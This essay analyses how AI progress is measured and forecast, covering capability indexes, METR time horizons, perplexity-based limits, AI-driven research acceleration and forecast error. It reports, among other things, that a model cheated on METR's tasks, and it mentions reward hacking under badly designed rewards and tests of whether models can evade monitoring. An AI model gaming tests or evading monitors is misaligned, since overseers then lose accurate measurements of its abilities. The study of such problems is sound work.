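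A long task, like a long passage, can be failed through a single error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and so completes a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. At 99% per step it would complete 82% of such tasks, and at 99.9% it would complete 98%. Each improvement removes most of the remaining errors, but the first raises the completion rate by 46 percentage points and the second by only 16. Steady exponential growth in compute can therefore look like slow progress, a sudden leap or a plateau in task scores.

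### A capability index

Single benchmarks have this problem badly. At first nearly every model fails, then scores shoot up, and soon the best models are close to full marks and the test can't tell them apart. The index that Ho and colleagues built combines many benchmarks to cover a wider range. It assumes that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

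C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50% when C equals D. If α is 1, it scores 73% when C is one unit above D, 88% when C is two units above, and 95% when C is three units above.

Nobody can observe C or D directly, so a program estimates them using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It starts every C and D at zero and adjusts them together until the formula fits the scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

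The researchers had to choose a zero and a unit for their scale, because the fit would be just as good if they added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. They set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. On this scale, the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024.

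The formula also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. This assumption works fairly well, but Claude models do better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's position even if no model had changed.

### METR's time horizon

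METR, the organisation that examined Anthropic's internal data, measures ability in human working time. Its researchers introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it starts by paying professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

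$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent usually finishes much sooner than a person would. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

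The table gives the values that Metavert read from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
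| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't show 95% or 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. As a rough guess from the formula, Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which would put its 99% horizon at only three or four minutes. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, the ratio between the length of tasks a model can sometimes do and the length it can do dependably will stay about the same.

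How fast the horizon grows depends on the starting year and the tasks. The original paper found that it had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same doubling time for the whole period, 196 days, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These rates equal 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year. The old tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks shortened that estimate by about a month. After a later correction, the estimate is 129 days, or a little over four months.

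The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The lengths of long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

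Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's attempt to extend the range of tasks it measures. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did poorly on work that needed judgment. METR's staff judged that none of the AI evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

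Even on technical work, success in the test overstates success on the job. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as contrived and the sample of people as small and biased. METR concedes much of the criticism of the tasks. A computer must be able to score them, they involve no cooperation, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the test with figures from inside two AI companies. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to a project, and someone who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a factor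 of three or four, which the messiness of real work could easily explain.

### A thousandfold increase in what?

A time horizon has a true zero, so twelve hours is twice six hours, but a system with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as intelligent. Some people nevertheless treat growth in horizons as growth in intelligence. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, February 2026) took the seven-month doubling in the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time and concluded that systems become over three times more capable each year. At that rate, they would be over 1,000 times as capable as today within six years.

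O'Neill and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. If it does, a thousandfold increase from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours would be 3,100 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. An AI that could reliably finish such projects alone would transform the software industry. But nobody would call an engineer who can run an eighteen-month project a thousand times as intelligent as a trainee who can handle only a morning's work.

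Treating hours as units of intelligence also gives strange results for AI itself. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12.0 hours. By that measure, three months of work on one product would have added more intelligence than the whole history of computing before then.

An index also cannot show how many times more capable one model is than another, because its zero is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a score of 1.60 and GPT-5 a score of 2.65, which is 66% higher. On Epoch AI's public scale, which has a different zero, the same models score about 125 and 150, a difference of 20%.

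The table compares the two models on five measures. The loss for GPT-5 is an approximation based on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which points out that OpenAI's figures changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on OpenAI's code | 0.91 | about 0.9 | almost none |
| Epoch AI's public index | about 125 | 150 | 20% |
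| Ho and colleagues' index | 1.60 | 2.65 | 66% |
| METR's 50% horizon, first set of tasks | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 26-fold |
| METR's 50% horizon, larger set of tasks | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold |

The index and the horizon agree better than the table suggests. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index score predicts the logarithm of its horizon quite well:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} \approx e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

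By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other.

Differences on the index mean more than ratios do, because they don't depend on where the zero is. But its units are equally spaced only under the assumed S-curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 88% to 95%. A differently shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

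Claims about speed also depend on the scale. In the report that Mowshowitz summarises, METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Naam puts the figure for the company's internal index at 1.9. That figure compares slopes, so it assumes that one point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also describes much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted as open to several interpretations.

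### Few models with both measurements

Forecasting ability from compute requires models for which both are known. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, searched the public record up to 12 August 2026 for such models. Of 62 selected systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both.

The two groups barely overlap because different information is published about open-weight and closed models. All 35 open-weight models in the sample had a compute estimate, but none had a horizon. All 26 models with a horizon were closed, and most closed models had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. A line fitted to the seven models with both figures would be of little use for judging today's leading systems, whose developers have stopped disclosing how much compute they use.

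Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73%) came from METR's programme. Since METR reports a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 models, the 52 results are probably 26 pairs. Counting each pair once would lower METR's share to about 58%. More than half the results would still depend on one set of tasks, and a flaw in those tasks would affect all of METR's results at once. Costa selected the systems for this purpose and doesn't claim that they represent everything published. Ho and colleagues' index, for instance, draws on many more benchmarks.

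A third finding is that measured growth can change when testers replace one version of a test with the next. Costa compared the seven models in the audit's data that METR had measured on both sets of tasks. A doubling on the first set corresponded to an increase of about 2.3-fold on the second. At that ratio, O'Neill and colleagues' thousandfold growth would have been about 4,000-fold on the newer tasks, with a 95% range from roughly 1,200 to 15,000. Neither figure is more correct, because they come from different mixtures of tasks and no natural mixture exists.

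### Prediction error as a speed limit

Pachocki proposed using prediction error to avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers often express the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and the recent model's loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1.

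Perplexity can score any language model, weak or strong, and does not saturate after a year or two as benchmarks do. It also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on compute alone would miss. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which abilities. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he named neither a first limit nor a date.

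Comparing companies' scores would be difficult because they train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this problem, while researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. A model can predict very well what people write, including their mistakes. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a little test data.

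Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If it could fall to zero, going from 0.99 to 0.76 would remove 23% of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.6, it would remove 59%. Near the floor, tiny improvements in the loss could accompany large gains in ability, so the loss may be a poor guide to how fast ability can grow.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December 2026 and published the company's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses the gains from later training, as GPT-4o and o3 illustrate. Those gains come above all from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's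 version of the capability index.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an index score of 137, while its o3 model had a loss of 0.902 and a score of 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit on loss. If the limit applied only to the first stage of training, they would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means. He would rather combine several checks, including an index measured after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

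The disagreement is narrower than it may look, because Pachocki had already listed the gains from reasoning as a weakness of perplexity and asked for limits based on other measurements too. Kaplan's figures are decisive only against a limit based on loss alone. They also count against perplexity as a measure of how much more intelligent AI has become, since by that measure OpenAI hardly progressed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

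### Open problems in mathematics

According to Pachocki, OpenAI tested its models on open mathematics problems for more than a year. Groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. That model answered one question after another, including some that OpenAI researchers with mathematics backgrounds had long thought about.

A capability index can barely register such a change. Most benchmarks use questions with known answers, which excludes open problems. If a benchmark of 300 questions did include a famous open problem, solving it would add a third of a percentage point, the same as any other question. METR's method also fails here, because it needs the time a person takes to finish the task, and no person has finished an open problem.

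Prediction error, or loss, is no better as a single scale of capability. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, and a loss of 0.76 is a further 0.15 lower. The first drop made a fluent chatbot better at reasoning, while the second, less than twice as large, led to solutions to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Nobody had predicted that this ability would appear at that loss.

The mathematical results also don't show that AI has advanced as far in all other work. Models from the same year could not design a useful evaluation for METR, and none of the newest models passed Epoch AI's trial on real office work. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can use reinforcement learning on enormous numbers of problems. There is no such check for a choice of research direction, and it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

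## Could AI research done by AI make growth accelerate?

Some improvements to AI are easy to check. For example, a test run will show whether a change to a training program lets a model reach the same loss with less compute. AI companies therefore use their own models to look for such changes, and each better model may find the next ones sooner. If this software feedback loop is strong enough, a growth rate such as threefold a year will rise over the decade.

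### The loop in one equation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight other researchers in September 2026, starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can be written as

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,R^{a}A^{-b}$$

A is the quality of the software, such as its algorithmic efficiency, and the left side is its yearly growth rate. R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. If a is 0.6, twice the effort makes software improve 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by 29%.

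As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire. If AI does it, better software means more or better researchers. In the simplest case, R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(a−b), so growth accelerates only if a is larger than b.

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With a = 0.35 and the same b, the next doubling takes about 11% more time. If the first doubling takes a year, software would become about 1,000 times better in ten years at a constant pace, 65,000 times better in the accelerating case, and 140 times better in the slowing case.

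In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so regularly that infinitely many of them fit into about fifteen years, at which point A would be infinite. This is called hyperbolic growth. No real software can become infinitely good, so a or b would have to change before then.

### How large are the returns?

The ratio of a to b is easier to estimate than either number alone. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing effort must have just made up for ideas getting harder to find, which means that

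$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of } A)}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of } R)}$$

Cunningham and colleagues put both growth factors at three. Algorithmic efficiency has risen about threefold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. This makes the ratio exactly 1, the border between slowing and accelerating growth.

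Other estimates of algorithmic progress give much lower or higher ratios. If effort has grown threefold a year, the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured on small models gives a ratio of 0.4, and Ho's best guess of tenfold gives 2.1. We therefore can't tell from history whether the loop would accelerate, and the roughly even odds that MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought give it seem reasonable. Older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady. AI research seems to need increasing effort too, but AI might be able to supply it.

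AI would also have to supply enough research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption that effort rises in proportion to A and ask how much more productive researchers become when their AI improves by one point on Epoch AI's capability index. They estimate that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. With a ratio of 1, progress would accelerate by itself if each point made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for progress to accelerate, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

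The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, but Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the claim taken literally would mean that the AI was worth as much as having every technical employee do everything, meetings included, at four times the speed. The post calls this very unlikely.

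However, the 15% threshold assumes a ratio of 1. If the ratio were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What could stop it

Testing new ideas takes chips, so a million extra AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to share the same hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that most of the rest went into experiments.

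To include this limit in the equation, suppose research effort depends on labour with weight s and on compute with weight 1 − s. If the supply of chips is fixed, effort grows only as A^s, and growth accelerates only if s × a exceeds b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, s would have to be above 0.83.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a much lower value of s. The company asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports median answers of 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If losing 30% of compute is about as bad as losing 40% of colleagues, compute matters more than labour, and s is about 0.4. Growth would then accelerate only if a were more than 2.4 times b. This is weak evidence, since the question was hypothetical and only 101 people answered. Cunningham and colleagues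 also report that a more formal attempt to measure how well labour can replace compute was inconclusive.

One reply is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments, and the condition goes back to a > b. This reply is weaker for ideas that only show their value in very large runs. Another reply is that better AI earns money for more chips. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. That growth can pay for a few years of expansion, but not for a decade unless the whole economy grows much faster.

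The gains could also run out. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI improves one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. AI might then turn to the other stage. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's computing power can get at most twice as fast. But some algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude without reaching a limit.

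Gundlach and colleagues found that many past gains appeared only at large scale, which raises a similar worry about what happens if training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that laboratories looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed compute, they would have had a reason to look for different methods.

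The philosopher David Thorstad objects that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. It requires the exponent a to stay above b through repeated doublings, even though the easiest ideas are found first and a shortage of any single input can break the feedback loop. This is a good reason to distrust any forecast that depends on the part of the curve that approaches infinity. But even a short acceleration could matter a great deal. If software now improves threefold a year, in the accelerating case it becomes 1,000 times better in under five years, and by then it is improving twice as fast as at the start.

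Acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. AI would then improve much faster at programming and mathematics, but at roughly the old pace on tasks that need judgment.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Mowshowitz, they saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic gains, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

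METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before draws on the 1.9-fold speed-up on the company's capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the 1.9 includes three models that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not released. An earlier calculation by Anthropic, without the newest models, gave 1.7. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change of pace.

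METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but calls that share very uncertain. If both estimates are right, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI is speeding up its research by a factor of about 1.7.

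In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a far larger gain, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, a company whose AI made half of its work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged would be only 1.85 times as fast overall. People may also use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were hardly worth doing, a problem METR (2026) describes in a survey of AI use at work.

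The amount of code has the same weakness. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

METR lists reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate overall progress, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look faster. On the other hand, AI may soon take over more of the research.

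The feedback loop alone would also not double the pace within a year. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, software would have to become 1,000 times better before its growth rate doubled, whereas a sudden 3.2-fold increase in research effort would double the growth rate immediately. The spread of coding agents through the company could be such an increase, and it would speed up research even if a were smaller than b. So METR's finding shows that AI can accelerate AI research, but not that the acceleration will sustain itself.

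### What the companies report about themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research AI does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. On the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude worked at this level in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

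The share of research work that an AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the research. If Claude did its 26% of the work at Anthropic instantly and gave no help with the rest, the company's research would go 1.35 times as fast. If people needed as long to supervise Claude as they once needed to do that work themselves, the research would go no faster.

OpenAI counts how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. It estimates that between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so part of the improvement could come from better delegation. Naam finds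 that between June and October, the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's progress has sped up far less than its use of agents has grown. The agents' working time rose 11-fold to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Yet according to iXBT's Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the leading models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 a year since late 2024, which makes the recent pace 17% faster. The survey of OpenAI's staff also suggests a modest effect. Losing 30% of its compute should reduce a team's output by at most 30%, so agents as valuable as that compute raise output by at most 43%.

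In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and scores on its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But in late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported.

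### How all of these can be true

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October finding can both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow if research effort stayed the same. If AI supplies the extra effort needed to keep the pace steady, it is a major factor in the gains even though progress doesn't accelerate.

The difference between the companies may also be real, if Anthropic's agents are further along or its researchers rely on them more. The companies compared different periods and used different tests in their indexes. AI can do much of the routine work without speeding up the step that limits progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI seldom did high-level planning, and staff there still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the company's newest models.

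Each company has an interest in what the public believes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its report, and investors like to hear about rapid progress. Evidence of acceleration also supports the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI sells the coding agents whose usefulness it reports. Google's finding of a steady pace could reassure regulators, while its chief's later statement makes its models look more impressive.

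These interests don't always lead to exaggeration. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later judged that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

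Redaction is a bigger problem than bias. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That may well be right, but outsiders can see only one slope on one company's index and must take METR's word for the rest. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models, and it can do this kind of work only if they allow it.

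### What acceleration does to a ten-year forecast

If algorithmic efficiency grew at twice its present exponential rate for ten years, it would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the total gain would be 3.5 billion-fold instead of 59,000-fold. METR's one year of data doesn't show that the faster pace would last that long.

The table applies the simple model to software that initially improves threefold a year and first doubles in about seven and a half months. The rows with feedback assume that AI supplies all the research effort and that this effort rises in proportion to A.

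| Case | Gain after 5 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with a = 0.35, b = 0.5 | 64 | 330 | 820 |
| Constant threefold growth | 243 | 6,600 | 59,000 |
| Feedback with a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | 1,900 | 160 million | infinite before year 10 |

If spending levels off around 2030, the recent trend gives 450- to 740-fold growth in hardware. In the slowing case, that would raise effective compute about 400,000- to 600,000-fold by 2036. In the accelerating case, 60-fold growth in hardware would be enough to reach the ten-billion-fold figure after eight years.

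Accelerating growth could look ordinary for years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes that this period lasts 18 months and that research becomes ten times as productive along the way. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, but any strong feedback loop would similarly produce most of its gain near the end.

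If acceleration is about as likely as not, a software gain of several hundredfold in ten years and one of more than a hundred millionfold are both serious possibilities, so a single central forecast is misleading. The constant-growth figure of 59,000 lies between them, but software would end up near it only if a and b were almost equal, or if people and chips kept making up for any shortfall from the loop.

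## How is AI progress forecast, and how fast does the error grow with time?

Most numerical forecasts of AI rely on trend extrapolation, which means measuring a growth rate and extending it into the future. Some forecasters instead compare the compute that companies will have with an estimate of how much a milestone would require, or look at how earlier technologies developed. Other forecasts rely on the judgment of experts, experienced forecasters and, recently, AI systems.

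### Extending a trend

A trend forecast usually starts from yearly measurements of a quantity such as the compute used in the largest training runs. The forecaster calculates the average growth rate and extends it into the future as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line doesn't show how far the real figures may differ from it.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the likely size of the error. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

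$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \mu + n_{t+1}$$

Here y is the logarithm, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The series has no tendency to return to its earlier trend after an unusually good or bad year, so the shocks add up.

A forecaster who looks T years ahead estimates μ from the last m yearly changes. The shocks still to come add K²T to the variance of the error (the square of its standard deviation). The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats that mistake for T years, which adds K²T²/m. The standard deviation of the error is therefore

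$$\sigma = K\sqrt{T + \frac{T^2}{m}}$$

Suppose K is 0.3 orders of magnitude, so that growth in a typical year misses its average by a factor of about two. With ten years of data, the formula gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | 95% range, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 4× |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8× |
| 5 | 0.8 | 40× |
| 10 | 1.3 | 400× |
| 20 | 2.3 | 40,000× |

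With that much noise, a forecast of ten-billion-fold growth in ten years would have a range of 25 million-fold to 4 trillion-fold, even if the trend continued throughout.

When the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, future shocks and misjudging the growth rate contribute equally to the error. Further out, misjudging the rate dominates, and the error grows almost in proportion to time. The error is larger when the record is short. METR's doubling time of a little over four months, for instance, is based on models released since 2023. If the rate were estimated from only three yearly changes, the factor at ten years would be about 7,000 instead of 400.

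The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few years of data, and may get it wrong. With ten years of data, allowing for this possible error raises the factor from 400 to about 1,000.

### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on historical cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer. They forecast each technology's cost from many different starting years, using only the five yearly changes before each start. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which looked up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

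The errors grew with time about as fast as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than they would if each year were independent. With the correction that best fits the data, the factor of 400 becomes about 3,000, or about 10,000 if the forecaster must also estimate K.

A K of 0.3 is a reasonable guess for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier. The cost of transistors fell about 40% a year with a K of 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell almost 60% a year with a K of 0.36. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship, which give a K of 0.24 and 0.37 for a technology that improves threefold a year. But nothing in their sample improved that fast, so both values are extrapolations.

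The test somewhat favored trend extrapolation. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. The researchers also tested costs, whereas the stock of AI chips and the spending on them are amounts. Their early work suggested that production departs from steady exponential growth more than cost does.

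Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units made so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that their errors usually had the same direction and a similar size, so one does not provide much of a check on the other.

### Errors the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the underlying growth rate never changes. Growth in AI chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, so the assumption has failed once for AI hardware. If algorithmic efficiency rose threefold a year for five years and then twofold a year for the next five, the ten-year gain would be about 7,800-fold instead of 59,000-fold.

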